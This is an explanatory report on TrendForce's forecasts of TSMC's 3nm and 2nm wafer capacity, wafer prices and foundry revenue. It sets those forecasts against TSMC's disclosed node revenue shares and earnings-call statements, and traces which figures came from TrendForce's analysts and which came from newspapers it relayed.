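# TrendForce's forecasts of TSMC's 3nm and 2nm capacity and of the share taken by AI chips

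## What TrendForce publishes and what TSMC discloses

TrendForce is a market research firm in Taipei that tracks electronics supply chains. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. Since about 2023, many published estimates of TSMC's most advanced processes, 3nm and 2nm, have carried TrendForce's name. They cover how many wafers TSMC can make, what those wafers cost and which customers get them. The estimates matter to anyone trying to work out how many AI accelerators (data-centre chips that train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs) the world can build, because TSMC makes most of them. TSMC doesn't publish wafer counts, prices or customer lists for either process.

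### The firm and its news service

TrendForce began in 2000, according to its *About Us* page, when Kevin Lin set up DRAMeXchange, an online platform for research on the memory chip market. It added display panels in 2004, LEDs in 2007 and green energy in 2010, and in 2015 it bought the Topology Research Institute, which covered semiconductors and telecoms. More than 200 people work there. The company earns its revenue from subscriptions, paid reports and consulting. TrendForce (2020) counted 500,000 member subscribers in technology and finance, and the company now says more than 60% of its clients are among the world's top 500 companies.

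In a short description of its methods, TrendForce says its analysts collect data first-hand from equipment brands, contract manufacturers and their suppliers, combine it with secondary sources, and build models around production capacity and process technology. The description includes no sample sizes, error ranges or record of past forecasts. TrendForce claims a reputation for accurate price forecasts in memory chips, which can soon be checked against market prices, but nobody outside TSMC can check an estimate of its 3nm capacity that way.

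TrendForce publishes its analysts' findings in paid reports and summarises some of them in free press releases, whose headlines usually end in "Says TrendForce". A typical release, *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (30 April 2026), attributes the shortage of 3nm wafers to AI chips moving from 4nm to 3nm between late 2025 and 2026, before high-end phone and PC processors have moved to 2nm in large numbers. TrendForce expects the world's 3nm capacity to pass that of 5/4nm by the end of 2026 and to rank second only to 28nm, a much older process, by 2027. The release gives no wafer counts and ends by referring readers to the report page and the sales department, so the figures behind the ranking are presumably in the paid reports.

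TrendForce's quarterly ranking of foundries by revenue is easier to check. Focus Taiwan reported that TrendForce put the top contract chipmakers' combined revenue at US$53.49 billion in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC reported revenue of US$40.2 billion for the same quarter, so an outsider can verify about three-quarters of the total from TSMC's accounts alone.

TrendForce News is a separate service. TrendForce's *Why subscribe?* lists its launch among the company's milestones for 2023. Its editors summarise stories from other outlets, many of them Taiwanese newspapers, under headlines that begin with "[News]". Each article carries a notice that the service "operates independently from our research team", but the notice is easy to miss because the articles share a website and logo with the analysts' releases.

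### Wafers, starts and capacity

Chipmakers print chips on silicon discs called wafers, which are 300 mm across in modern fabs. The usual measure of a fab's size is wafers per month, with 180K meaning 180,000. A node is a generation of manufacturing process. TSMC's 3nm and 2nm nodes (N3 and N2) are the two most advanced that it has in volume production in 2026. The numbers are generation names and need not match any dimension on the chip. Each node includes several variants. heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* points out that TSMC counts its 4nm variants, which are used for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and AMD's MI300 series, as part of the 5nm generation. TSMC's 5nm figures therefore include much of the AI boom up to 2025.

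Installed capacity is the number of wafers a fab could start each month with the tools it has. Wafer starts are the wafers that actually enter production that month, and utilisation is starts divided by capacity. A wafer on an advanced node then spends some months in the fab before TSMC can ship it. This delay hardly matters in a steady state. While a node is growing, however, starts trail capacity as new tools come into use, and shipments trail starts because they reflect the smaller number of wafers that entered production several months earlier.

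TSMC's 2nm node shows the delay. Volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2025, but TSMC's results for the first quarter of 2026, *台積公司2026年第一季每股盈餘新台幣22.08元* (2026), list no 2nm share of revenue. The node first appears in the second quarter, at 3%. In the meantime, the wafers went into inventory. TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) gives 74 days of inventory. The *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives 80 days for the first quarter of 2026 and 87 for the second, and on that call the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, attributed the latest rise mainly to 2nm.

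The figure for a node's capacity depends partly on how one counts tools shared with other nodes. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the company was converting 5nm tools in Tainan to 3nm work and sharing capacity flexibly among the 7nm, 5nm and 3nm nodes. Two careful analysts could therefore give different figures for 3nm capacity in the same buildings.

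Published figures for TSMC's 3nm production differ. Supply-chain sources quoted in TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) put capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. The brokerage Wedbush, cited in TrendForce's *TSMC’s 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026), estimated wafer starts at 150,000 a month in the first half. Together, these figures would imply utilisation of 86% to 94%, which would be odd for a node in such high demand. The estimates more likely differ because they come from different sources and cover slightly different months of a rapid expansion.

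### Where the 180K figure comes from

TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026), published on its website on 27 April 2026, is a TrendForce News item rather than a forecast by its analysts. It credits the figure to Economic Daily News, a Taiwanese business newspaper, which cited unnamed supply-chain sources. Those sources put the capacity of TSMC's 3nm fabs in Taiwan at 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. They had expected 150,000 by the end of 2026 and now expected 180,000. The analysts' own release three days later agrees with the article on the direction of change but gives no comparable figure.

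The article also switches between measures. The headline refers to "capacity", but the 3nm starting point of 120,000 to 130,000 is "monthly output". For 2nm, the article calculates growth from "wafer input" at the end of 2025 to "capacity" at the end of 2026, so some of that growth may only reflect the change in measure. The stated 3nm increase of "more than 40%" is correct from the middle of the starting range, but the increase is 38% from 130,000 and 50% from 120,000.

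Multiplying a year-end monthly figure by twelve also overstates the year's total when production rises during the year. If 3nm production climbed steadily from 125K to 180K wafers a month during 2026, the fabs would start about 1.8 million wafers that year. Multiplying 180K by twelve gives 2.16 million, which is nearly a fifth too high. Shipments would be below even 1.8 million because each wafer spends months in production.

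The 180K figure may still be right. Wedbush later arrived at the same number, counted as wafer starts, for early in the fourth quarter. But the figure came from a newspaper's anonymous sources, and the weight a reader should give it depends on them. From here on, this report credits a figure to TrendForce only when its analysts produced it, and otherwise to the newspaper, bank or broker whose number TrendForce News relayed. A figure from TrendForce's analysts is not necessarily better than the others. They also rely on unnamed supply-chain contacts, though the firm says they combine what they collect with secondary sources and build their models from both.

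### What TSMC discloses

Only TSMC knows the true numbers, and it regularly releases a few of them. Every quarter it publishes its revenue, the share of wafer revenue from each node, and a breakdown of revenue by product type. It also reports its total wafer shipments. The data site Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)* lists 15.02 million for 2025 in 12-inch (300 mm) equivalents, which count smaller wafers in proportion to their area.

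That total covers every node from the newest to those decades old, which limits its use. Dolphin Research's *TSM* (2026) puts shipments in the first quarter of 2026 at 4.174 million wafers and the average price at US$8,601. The average is TSMC's whole revenue divided by the number of wafers shipped, so it includes income from packaging and other services, and it is far from the price of any advanced wafer. If Wedbush's count of 150K starts a month is right, 3nm made up about 11% of the wafers that quarter, but it brought in 25% of wafer revenue.

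TSMC's other public disclosures are statements at its quarterly earnings calls and its technology symposiums for customers, which give specific buildings and dates. In April Wei announced 3nm production at a new fab in Tainan for the first half of 2027, in Arizona for the second half of that year and in Japan for 2028, but he gave no wafer count for this plan. In October he added another Tainan fab for the first half of 2028, as 张 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The dates are still of some use as a test, because none of the new fabs starts volume production before 2027. Any growth to 180K within 2026 therefore has to come from existing sites, through converted 5nm tools, added equipment and higher productivity.

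Management described utilisation as "higher" in both of the first two quarters of 2026 but gave no percentage or breakdown by node. Huang said that the gross margin on 3nm would pass the company's average in the second half of the year, but declined to give a figure for after that. TSMC says that it has more than 500 customers and plans capacity with them two to three years ahead, but it does not publish how many wafers each customer gets on each node.

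The quarterly shares are therefore the best regular evidence on 3nm and 2nm from the company itself. 3nm first brought in revenue in the third quarter of 2023. TSMC (2025) put its share at 23% for the third quarter of 2025, and TSMC (2026) reported 28% for the fourth. TSMC (2026) first listed 2nm in its results for the second quarter of 2026. The latest figures, which put 2nm at 8%, are in 黃 (2026), *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, a report on TSMC's October results by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk.

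| Quarter | 5nm | 3nm | 2nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Q23 | 37% | 6% | – |
| 4Q23 | 35% | 15% | – |
| 1Q24 | 37% | 9% | – |
| 2Q24 | 35% | 15% | – |
| 3Q24 | 32% | 20% | – |
| 4Q24 | 34% | 26% | – |
| 1Q25 | 36% | 22% | – |
| 2Q25 | 36% | 24% | – |
| 3Q25 | 37% | 23% | – |
| 4Q25 | 35% | 28% | – |
| 1Q26 | 36% | 25% | – |
| 2Q26 | 33% | 30% | 3% |
| 3Q26 | 28% | 33% | 8% |

*Share of TSMC's wafer revenue by node. A dash means that TSMC listed no share for 2nm.*

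The 3nm share of TSMC's revenue drops in the first quarter of every year, even though TSMC does not remove 3nm capacity each winter. Phone makers buy most heavily in the second half, and TSMC's smartphone revenue fell by 11% in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue share depends on what customers took delivery of and the prices they paid, so it does not measure how much the fabs could make.

A node's share of wafer revenue can also fall while its revenue holds steady, if the total is growing. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, the 5nm share fell from 36% to 28% while TSMC's total revenue rose from US$35.9 billion to US$46.7 billion. Using total revenue as a rough stand-in for wafer revenue, 5nm revenue was about US$13 billion in both quarters, while 3nm revenue rose from about US$9 billion to more than US$15 billion. For 2nm, rounding to whole percentages also matters, because a reported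 3% could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, a difference of up to a sixth in either direction.

Converting these shares into wafer counts requires the average price per wafer, which TSMC does not disclose. In the second quarter of 2026, 3nm brought in at most US$12.1 billion, 30% of total revenue. At an illustrative average price of US$20,000 per 3nm wafer, that would be about 200,000 wafers a month. At US$25,000, it would be about 160,000. The difference of about 40,000 wafers a month is larger than the increase from 150,000 to 180,000 reported in April.

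## Forecasts of 3nm and 2nm wafer capacity

### What TrendForce's analysts have forecast

TrendForce has published little publicly about how many 3nm or 2nm wafers TSMC can make. Its main public forecast, released in April 2026, ranks process nodes by capacity across all chipmakers. It puts 3nm ahead of 5/4nm by the end of 2026 and behind only 28nm by 2027. Samsung and Intel lag behind on 3nm, so the 3nm forecast depends largely on TSMC's plans.

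The forecast is based on an unusual overlap between customers: AI chips reached 3nm before most high-end phone and PC chips had left it. TSMC has traditionally started a new node with phone chips, because a good yield (the share of chips that work) is easier to reach on small chips, according to a TechNews story that TrendForce's *Earnings Call Preview* (2026) relayed. 3nm customers could not easily switch to another manufacturer, since companies finalise most chip designs one to three years ahead. TrendForce calls TSMC's position as sole supplier temporary, but its analysts still expect 3nm to move up the ranking through 2027.

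Four years earlier, in August 2022, TrendForce was worried about a shortage of customers for 3nm, which had not yet entered volume production. *Intel Orders Delayed, TSMC Slows Three-Nanometer Expansion* (2022) reported that Intel had twice postponed production of the graphics part that TSMC was to make for its Meteor Lake PC processor, first from the second half of 2022 to the first half of 2023, and then to the end of that year. As a result, Intel had given up nearly all the 3nm capacity it had booked for 2023, which left Apple as the only customer in the first wave. TrendForce wrote that TSMC had decided to slow its expansion to avoid leaving expensive tools idle, and had told equipment suppliers that it would change its 2023 orders. TrendForce thought TSMC's capital spending in 2023 might fall below the 2022 level, and expected 3nm to get back on track in 2024 with chips from AMD, MediaTek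 and Qualcomm.

TSMC replied through the newspaper Economic Daily that it did not comment on individual customers and that its expansion was "proceeding as planned", in the translation quoted in APH Networks' *TSMC Comments on Intel 3nm Order Rumors*. Gizchina gave the phrase as "progressing on schedule". Intel repeated that Meteor Lake would arrive in 2023. These replies settled little, because TSMC gave no wafer target that an outsider could check and Intel did not address the order for its graphics part. Zafar, in *TSMC Responds To Reports Of Slippages In Advanced Chipmaking Technology*, called TSMC's answer boilerplate and noted that a second firm, Isaiah Research, had also reported delays.

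Later reporting supports what TrendForce said about TSMC's customers. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Attracts Influx of 3nm Customers* (2024) cites a report by the South Korean outlet The Elec that Apple was the only buyer of TSMC's first 3nm process throughout 2023. Having only one customer makes a slower expansion plausible, but it doesn't show that TSMC changed its plans because of Intel.

TrendForce has also forecast where companies will make advanced chips. In December 2023 it expected Taiwan's share of world capacity at 16/14nm and newer nodes to fall from 68% that year to 60% by 2027, and the US share to rise from 12% to 17%. In a February 2024 release on Japan, TrendForce (2024) mentioned 5nm or 3nm only as a possibility for a third TSMC plant there. TSMC has since chosen 3nm for its second plant in Japan.

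### Why TSMC started adding 3nm capacity again

If press estimates are comparable, TSMC's 3nm capacity grew quickly through 2024 and then barely grew for about a year. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 3nm Capacity Hits 100,000 Wafers Next Year, Driven by New Projects* (2023) relayed a September 2023 report by the Taiwanese financial site MoneyDJ, which put capacity at about 60,000 wafers a month and expected 100,000 by the second half of 2024. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, reported in July 2024 that output had reached 100,000 and would rise to 125,000 by the end of that year. Economic Daily News's sources put capacity at 120,000 to 130,000 at the end of 2025.

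Such a pause would fit TSMC's normal practice. In April 2026 Wei said TSMC had historically not added capacity to a node once it reached its target. It reserves land in Taiwan for the newest node, which needs to be close to the company's research and development. A new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, so a late addition risks opening after the main customers have moved to a newer node. Stopping at the target also has a financial benefit. Huang said gross margins on older nodes are generally very high once TSMC has fully depreciated the equipment.

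Wei attributed the break with this practice to AI demand. The shortage had been visible for some months. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans 12 New Advanced Process and Packaging Fabs in Taiwan* relayed a November 2025 Liberty Times report that 3nm capacity was too tight to manage without further expansion, and that TSMC might invest in up to 12 new wafer and packaging plants in Taiwan the following year. In July 2026 TSMC gave a similar number, 13, but spread over "the next several years". It also raised its 2026 capital budget from US$52–56 billion to US$60–64 billion. The new 3nm fabs still come too late for 2026, although in October TSMC brought the Arizona start forward slightly, to the third quarter of 2027, as 张 reported.

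### What the press expected for the end of 2026

MoneyDJ made the earliest detailed forecast for 2nm. TrendForce's *TSMC Sets Up 2nm Pilot Line* (2025) reported MoneyDJ's estimate of 60,000 to 65,000 wafers a month in Hsinchu, and the same number in Kaohsiung, by the end of 2026 or early 2027. The headline gave only the top of the combined range, 130,000 by 2026, and omitted the later date.

MoneyDJ's sources had also expected more than 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Liberty Times later lowered that to 40,000, according to Taiwan News. By April 2026, Economic Daily News put actual wafer input at the end of 2025 at 30,000 to 40,000 a month and reported 50,000 to 60,000 starts a month for the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026). The ramp therefore seems to have begun up to half a year later than MoneyDJ's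 sources had expected.

Foreign outlets relayed two forecasts from September 2026. 정승필 (2026), in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*, reported figures from Taiwan's United Daily News on the Korean site iNews24. 董静, in *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片*, reported figures from a new Economic Daily News report on Wallstreetcn.

| Published | Original source | Relayed by | 3nm | 2nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
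| January 2025 | MoneyDJ | TrendForce | – | 120K–130K |
| 2025 | Liberty Times | Taiwan News | – | nearly 100K |
| January 2026 | Commercial Times | TrendForce | – | 100K |
| January 2026 | Liberty Times | TrendForce | 160K | 140K |
| April 2026 | Economic Daily News | TrendForce | 180K, up from 150K | nearly 100K |
| August 2026 | Economic Daily News | TrendForce | 180K | nearly 100K |
| 7 September 2026 | Wedbush, in Commercial Times | TrendForce | 180K | – |
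| 14 September 2026 | United Daily News | 정승필 | 180K | 90K |
| 28 September 2026 | Economic Daily News | 董静 | nearly 180K | 120K |

*Forecasts of TSMC's wafers per month at the end of 2026. MoneyDJ's range is for the end of 2026 or early 2027. The August and Wedbush figures for 3nm are wafer starts early in the fourth quarter. A dash means that the report gave no figure.*

Five reports forecast 3nm capacity of 180K, but they may not be independent. Three of them come from Economic Daily News. Wedbush forecasts a rise from 150K in the first half to 180K early in the fourth quarter, the same path that Economic Daily News had attributed to unnamed sources five weeks earlier. Wedbush and the newspaper may well have spoken to the same people.

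The August report forecast 180K two to three months earlier than the April report did, and its figure was for wafers entering production, whereas April's was for capacity. Since a fab can't start more wafers than it has capacity for, 180K starts in October is a stronger forecast than 180K of capacity in December.

The conflicting press figures for 3nm in the first half of 2026 also imply different amounts of growth still to come. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) relayed a late-May Commercial Times report that capacity had risen from about 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026 to between 160,000 and 175,000 in the second quarter. On those figures, most of the year's growth came in the spring, and only 5,000 to 20,000 wafers a month were left to add before reaching 180,000. According to the August report, starts rose to just under 150,000 in the first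 half, which leaves about 30,000 to add. The two reports would agree if "nearly 150,000" were an average for the half-year, because the midpoint between 130,000 and 160,000–175,000 is 145,000 to 152,500, but the August report describes it as a level that TSMC had reached. TSMC's revenue figures don't show which report is right, since 3nm revenue grew by roughly a third in the second quarter and by more than a quarter in the third.

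The two September forecasts for 2nm were made only two weeks apart but differ by 30,000 wafers a month. United Daily News reported that TSMC had recently shared its 2nm and 3nm plans for 2027 with suppliers. Economic Daily News attributed the increase it reported to Apple, Nvidia, AMD and others raising their bookings by 10% to 20%. Bookings are weaker evidence of what TSMC will build than plans shared with suppliers. Wei said in July that he believed each customer's forecast of its own demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", and that TSMC therefore judges the total itself. TSMC also couldn't build new fabs for the extra orders within three months, so reaching 120K by December would require tools that were already on their way.

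The article on the 120,000 forecast also mistakenly describes the figure as reaching the 2027 target two years early, when the end of 2026 is at most one year early. The market had expected 110,000 to 140,000 for 2027, so 120,000 would fall within that range early. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, gives 80,000 to 100,000 as the usual range of forecasts for the end of 2026, with some as high as 140,000.

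### Checking the forecasts against TSMC's statements

TSMC has made several statements about 2nm that can be compared with these numbers. At its 2026 North American technology symposium, senior vice president Cliff Hou (侯永清) said that five 2nm fabs would ramp up during the year, two in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung. This rules out very little, because 90,000 wafers a month would average 18,000 per fab and 140,000 would average 28,000, and TSMC has not disclosed how large each fab is or how far along it will be by December.

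Hou also said that 2nm's first-year output would be 45% higher than 3nm's in 2023. TSMC has published neither figure, but MoneyDJ's estimate of 60,000 wafers a month for 3nm in September 2023 suggests an upper limit. If the 3nm fabs had run at that level all year, 2nm would average 87,000 wafers a month in its first year. A steady climb from 35,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2026 would average 67,500, and a climb to 120,000 would average 77,500, both below that limit.

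The Liberty Times forecast of 140K gives an average of 87,500, which would require the 3nm fabs to have run at full capacity throughout 2023, when Apple was their only customer and TSMC reported no 3nm revenue until the third quarter. Counting finished wafers instead of starts would make the forecast more plausible, because many wafers started late in 2026 won't be finished until 2027. But 140K is still the least likely figure in the table by this comparison, and the newspapers' own counts for the first half of 2026 support that conclusion.

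In its third statement, TSMC expects capacity to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. This figure covers 2nm and A16 together, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*, citing Reuters. A16 is the next process in the 2nm family and delivers power through the back of the chip. Two years of 70% growth would multiply capacity by 2.89 (1.7 × 1.7). The resulting number of wafers depends on whether growth is measured from the last month of 2026 or from the average for the year.

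| Forecast for end of 2026 | × 2.89, end of 2028 | Average for 2026 | × 2.89, average for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90K | 260K | 62.5K | 181K |
| 100K | 289K | 67.5K | 195K |
| 120K | 347K | 77.5K | 224K |

*2nm and A16 wafers per month. The averages assume a steady climb from 35K at the end of 2025.*

If the year-end figure is 100,000 wafers a month, the 2028 figure is 94,000 wafers a month higher when calculated from year-end capacity than from the yearly average. Part of this gap arises because capacity in a year of growth is higher in December than on average. But multiplying a year-end forecast by 2.89 and treating the result as typical production for 2028 gives a figure nearly 50% above the one based on the yearly average.

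Commercial Times seems to have used something closer to the lower figure. According to TrendForce, the newspaper forecast in September that combined 2nm and 3nm capacity would exceed 400,000 wafers a month by 2028, based on TSMC's growth guidance and market estimates. Adding 195,000 for 2nm to the 200,000 to 210,000 that Economic Daily News expected for 3nm in 2027 gives about 400,000. Using the year-end base instead would give nearly 500,000.

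In October Wei said that the yearly capacity of the 2nm family would more than double in 2027, according to the transcript published by 张. Because he referred to yearly capacity, the 70% is more likely to mean growth between yearly totals. More than doubling in 2027 is also faster than 70% growth, so TSMC either expects slower growth in 2028 or has raised its plan since the spring.

United Daily News's forecast for 2027 looks low compared with that statement. It had 2nm capacity rising from 90K at the end of 2026 to 110K by the middle of 2027. If capacity reached 90K at the end of 2026, it would average about 62.5K that year, and doubling that would require an average above 125K in 2027. TSMC would have to add capacity much faster in the second half of 2027 to reach that average. If capacity instead reached 100K at the end of 2026, it would have to rise steadily to about 170K by the end of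 2027 for average capacity to double.

The same newspaper's 3nm forecast for 2027 would also be hard to meet. It expected 210K by mid-2027, 30K more than at the end of 2026. Of the new fabs, only the first in Tainan is due to begin volume production by then, and Wei estimates that a fab needs one to two years to ramp up, so most of the increase would have to come from converted tools and higher productivity. Economic Daily News expected 200K to 210K at some point in 2027, which left more time for the new fabs to contribute.

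董静 also gives a growth rate of about 25% a year for 3nm capacity between 2022 and 2027, which would roughly triple it. At that rate, a base of 60,000 would grow to about 183,000 in 2027. Reaching 200,000 to 210,000 would require a 2022 base of 66,000 to 69,000, more than MoneyDJ's sources reported even in September 2023. The comparison is rough because the article doesn't specify whether the growth rate uses yearly averages or year-end capacity.

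### Whether 3nm has passed 5nm

The April ranking by TrendForce's analysts is partly testable with TSMC's revenue shares, since TSMC's 5nm figures include 4nm. In the third quarter of 2026, 3nm brought in 33% of wafer revenue and 5nm 28%. Revenue from a node is the number of wafers shipped times the average price, so:

(3nm wafers × 3nm price) ÷ (5nm wafers × 5nm price) = 33 ÷ 28 ≈ 1.18

TSMC therefore shipped more 3nm than 5nm wafers only if 3nm wafers sold at a premium of less than about 18% over 5nm wafers. Because TSMC rounds the shares to whole percentages, the threshold could be anywhere from 14% to 22%. In the second quarter, 3nm's share was 30% and 5nm's was 33%, so TSMC could have shipped more 3nm wafers only if they were cheaper than 5nm wafers. That is very unlikely for the newer process, so if 3nm has passed 5nm in shipments, it almost certainly did so in the third quarter or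 later.

However, TrendForce's forecast is for capacity at the end of the year, and wafers shipped in the third quarter had entered production some months earlier. Suppose that those shipments reflect starts of about 150K a month and that starts then rose to 180K, as the press reported. If 5nm capacity stayed the same and both nodes had equal utilization, 3nm capacity would exceed 5nm capacity at the end of 2026 as long as a 3nm wafer cost less than about 1.41 times as much as a 5nm wafer. TSMC's conversion of 5nm tools to 3nm makes this condition easier to meet, because it reduces 5nm capacity while adding 3nm capacity.

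That supports the forecast for TSMC if the press figures for 3nm are about right. Worldwide, 3nm capacity is slightly less likely to exceed 5nm and 4nm capacity, because Samsung also has capacity at those two nodes. TSMC's accounts cannot be used to test the forecast that 3nm will rank second behind 28nm in 2027, because that ranking depends on the capacity of many other foundries at older nodes.

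## Forecasts of wafer prices and TSMC's revenue

Anyone can score TrendForce's revenue forecasts against TSMC's accounts. Press releases from September 2024 and March 2026 each forecast growth for a full year.

### Revenue growth in 2025 and 2026

TrendForce's *AI Deployment and Supply Chain Recovery from High Inventory Levels*, from September 2024, forecast that world foundry revenue would grow by 20% in 2025, after 16% in 2024. TSMC would grow faster than the average and the other foundries by nearly 12%. The release gave no figure for TSMC, but the other two numbers imply one. TSMC had 64.4% of the market in 2024 by TrendForce's later count, so:

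(20% − 35.6% × 12%) ÷ 64.4% ≈ 24%

TSMC did much better than that. *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (Chang and Huang, 2026) reports TrendForce's finding that TSMC's revenue rose 36.1% in 2025 to US$122.54 billion, or 69.9% of the market. TSMC's own figures are US$122.4 billion and 35.9%, according to Manufacturing Dive. TrendForce's revenue and share figures imply that the world market grew by about 25%, from US$140 billion to US$175 billion, and that the other foundries grew by only about 6%. The forecast for the whole market was therefore about five percentage points too low, and the error would have been larger if TrendForce hadn't also overestimated TSMC's competitors.

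TrendForce probably had no company guidance to repeat in September 2024, because TSMC usually gives its forecast for a year in January of that year. TrendForce's forecast of 20% was slightly closer to the result than a simpler baseline, which assumes that the market would keep growing at the 2024 rate of 16%.

On 19 March 2026, TrendForce's *Strong AI Momentum to Drive 24.8% Growth in Foundry Revenue in 2026* (2026) forecast world foundry revenue of about US$218.8 billion and growth of around 32% for TSMC. In January, Wei had given TSMC's own guidance of close to 30% growth in US dollars on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC raised that to above 30% in April, according to TechInsights' *Order Activity Stabilizes After Slight Cooldown* (2026), later to slightly above 40%, and in October to about 44%, as 张 reported.

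| | TrendForce's forecast | TSMC's guidance at the time | Result or latest guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | +20% | – | about +25% |
| TSMC, 2025 | above average (implied: +24%) | – | +36.1% |
| Other foundries, 2025 | nearly +12% | – | about +6% |
| TSMC, 2026 | about +32% | close to +30% | about +44% |
| World, 2026 | +24.8% | – | about +31% if other foundries don't grow |

*Growth in foundry revenue in US dollars. The 2025 results are TrendForce's count or follow from it. The 2026 figure for TSMC is its October guidance.*

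TrendForce's March forecast was about two percentage points closer than TSMC's own guidance, but still 12 points too low. TrendForce had more information than TSMC did in January, because TSMC had since reported its January and February revenue. TSMC had also guided for first-quarter revenue 38% higher than a year earlier, so TrendForce's forecast of 32% growth for the year required a slowdown in the remaining quarters. Growth sped up instead. TSMC's revenue for the first three quarters came to US$122.8 billion, already more than in all of 2025. The forecast would be right only if fourth-quarter revenue fell to about US$39 billion, but TSMC expects US$52.3–54.3 billion.

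The world forecast of US$218.8 billion is almost certainly too low as well. If TSMC grows by 44%, the other foundries' combined revenue would have to fall by a fifth to match it, but TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) shows revenue rising at all of the ten largest foundries in the second quarter. DIGITIMES also underestimated the year, forecasting growth of up to 30% for Taiwan's foundries, most of whose revenue is TSMC's.

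On 3 December 2026, Design & Reuse's *AI-Driven Foundry Boom* still quoted the old figure of 24.8% as TrendForce's projection for the year. The contents list of TrendForce's *Foundry Market Bulletin* (2026) for 3 August includes projected changes to Taiwanese foundries' 2026 revenue, so paying subscribers have had newer figures since at least then.

### Price increases

TrendForce's analysts also made their clearest public statement on prices in the March release. They wrote that TSMC had raised 2026 prices on all nodes at 5/4nm and below because it expected those nodes to stay full through the end of the year, and that further increases could follow. They gave no percentages. The public summary of TrendForce's *Foundry Market Bulletin* (2026) for 7 September lists price increases among the reasons TSMC should do better in 2027, but it also gives no figures for them.

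The forecasts of price increases all come from the press, and TSMC has not confirmed any of the figures. In January, Huang described the company's pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic". In May 2026, Commercial Times reported, in an article relayed by TrendForce, that TSMC would raise 3nm prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year and perhaps by another 5–10% in 2027. DIGITIMES's *台積電傳2027年起漲價最高達10% HPC額外訂單加收溢價* (2026) reported in July that prices would rise by up to 10% from 2027 on both advanced and older nodes, with a premium on extra orders for high-performance computing (HPC), the category that includes AI accelerators. The two reports agree fairly well about 2027. If TSMC imposed the full 15% and then 5–10%, a 3nm wafer would cost 21–27% more in 2027 than in mid-2026, but the increase could be much smaller because 15% is the maximum reported.

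TrendForce's quarterly reports often mention rising average selling prices. The average can rise without any price increase if customers buy a larger share of expensive wafers. *AI Demand Drives 4Q25 Global Top 10 Foundries Revenue Up 2.6% QoQ* (2026) reported that in the fourth quarter of 2025 TSMC shipped slightly fewer wafers but its revenue rose 2%, because chips for the iPhone 17 had increased the proportion of 3nm wafers. Revenue could have risen this way even if TSMC's prices had stayed the same.

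### Does a 2nm wafer cost 50% more than a 3nm wafer?

In *TSMC Extends Foundry Lead as AI Chip Demand Surges*, a March 2026 post on the SemiWiki forum, Nenni credited TrendForce with the claim that TSMC charges roughly 50% more for 2nm wafers than for 3nm wafers and plans no discounts. The post mostly summarises TrendForce's foundry ranking of 12 March, but the text of that release does not mention a 2nm premium. The post also gives TSMC's 2025 revenue as US$122.9 billion instead of US$122.54 billion.

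The claim appears in a news article from seven months earlier, TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Node Reportedly Set for 60K Monthly Output in 2026* (2025). The price, up to US$30,000 per 2nm wafer and 50% above 3nm, came from Liberty Times, and the point about discounts came from the technology site Wccftech. The article attributes to TrendForce itself only the much weaker statement that customers should expect higher prices. In September 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Raising N3P Prices 20% Ahead of 2nm Era* (2025) relayed a similar claim from China Times. The 50% figure therefore came from a newspaper, and later readers wrongly credited it to TrendForce's analysts.

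The press had been reporting a price of about US$30,000 for a 2nm wafer for some time. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* cited China Times for a price above US$30,000, up from an earlier expectation of US$25,000. TechSpot credited the same price to industry sources quoted in Commercial Times, a sister paper of China Times, so both sites may have relayed the same report.

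In October 2025, TechNode (2025) reported a premium of only 10–20% for 2nm wafers over 3nm. It also put the 2nm price at around US$30,000, so the disagreement is about the 3nm price. A 50% premium implies US$20,000 for a 3nm wafer, while TechNode gave US$25,000–27,000. Wccftech gave the same range, with the lower price for N3E and the higher one for N3P, a later 3nm variant, and attributed the small premium to an increase in 3nm prices. PhoneArena arrived at a much lower 2nm price, US$22,000–24,000, by taking the 10–20% premium from one report and adding it to the old 3nm price of US$20,000 from another.

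| Report | 3nm | 2nm | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty Times, relayed by TrendForce | US$20,000 (implied) | up to US$30,000 | 50% |
| TechNode | US$25,000–27,000 | about US$30,000 | 10–20% |
| PhoneArena | US$20,000 | US$22,000–24,000 | 10–20% |
| China Times, relayed by Tom's Hardware | – | above US$30,000 | – |

*Reported prices per wafer. A dash means that the report, as relayed, gave no figure.*

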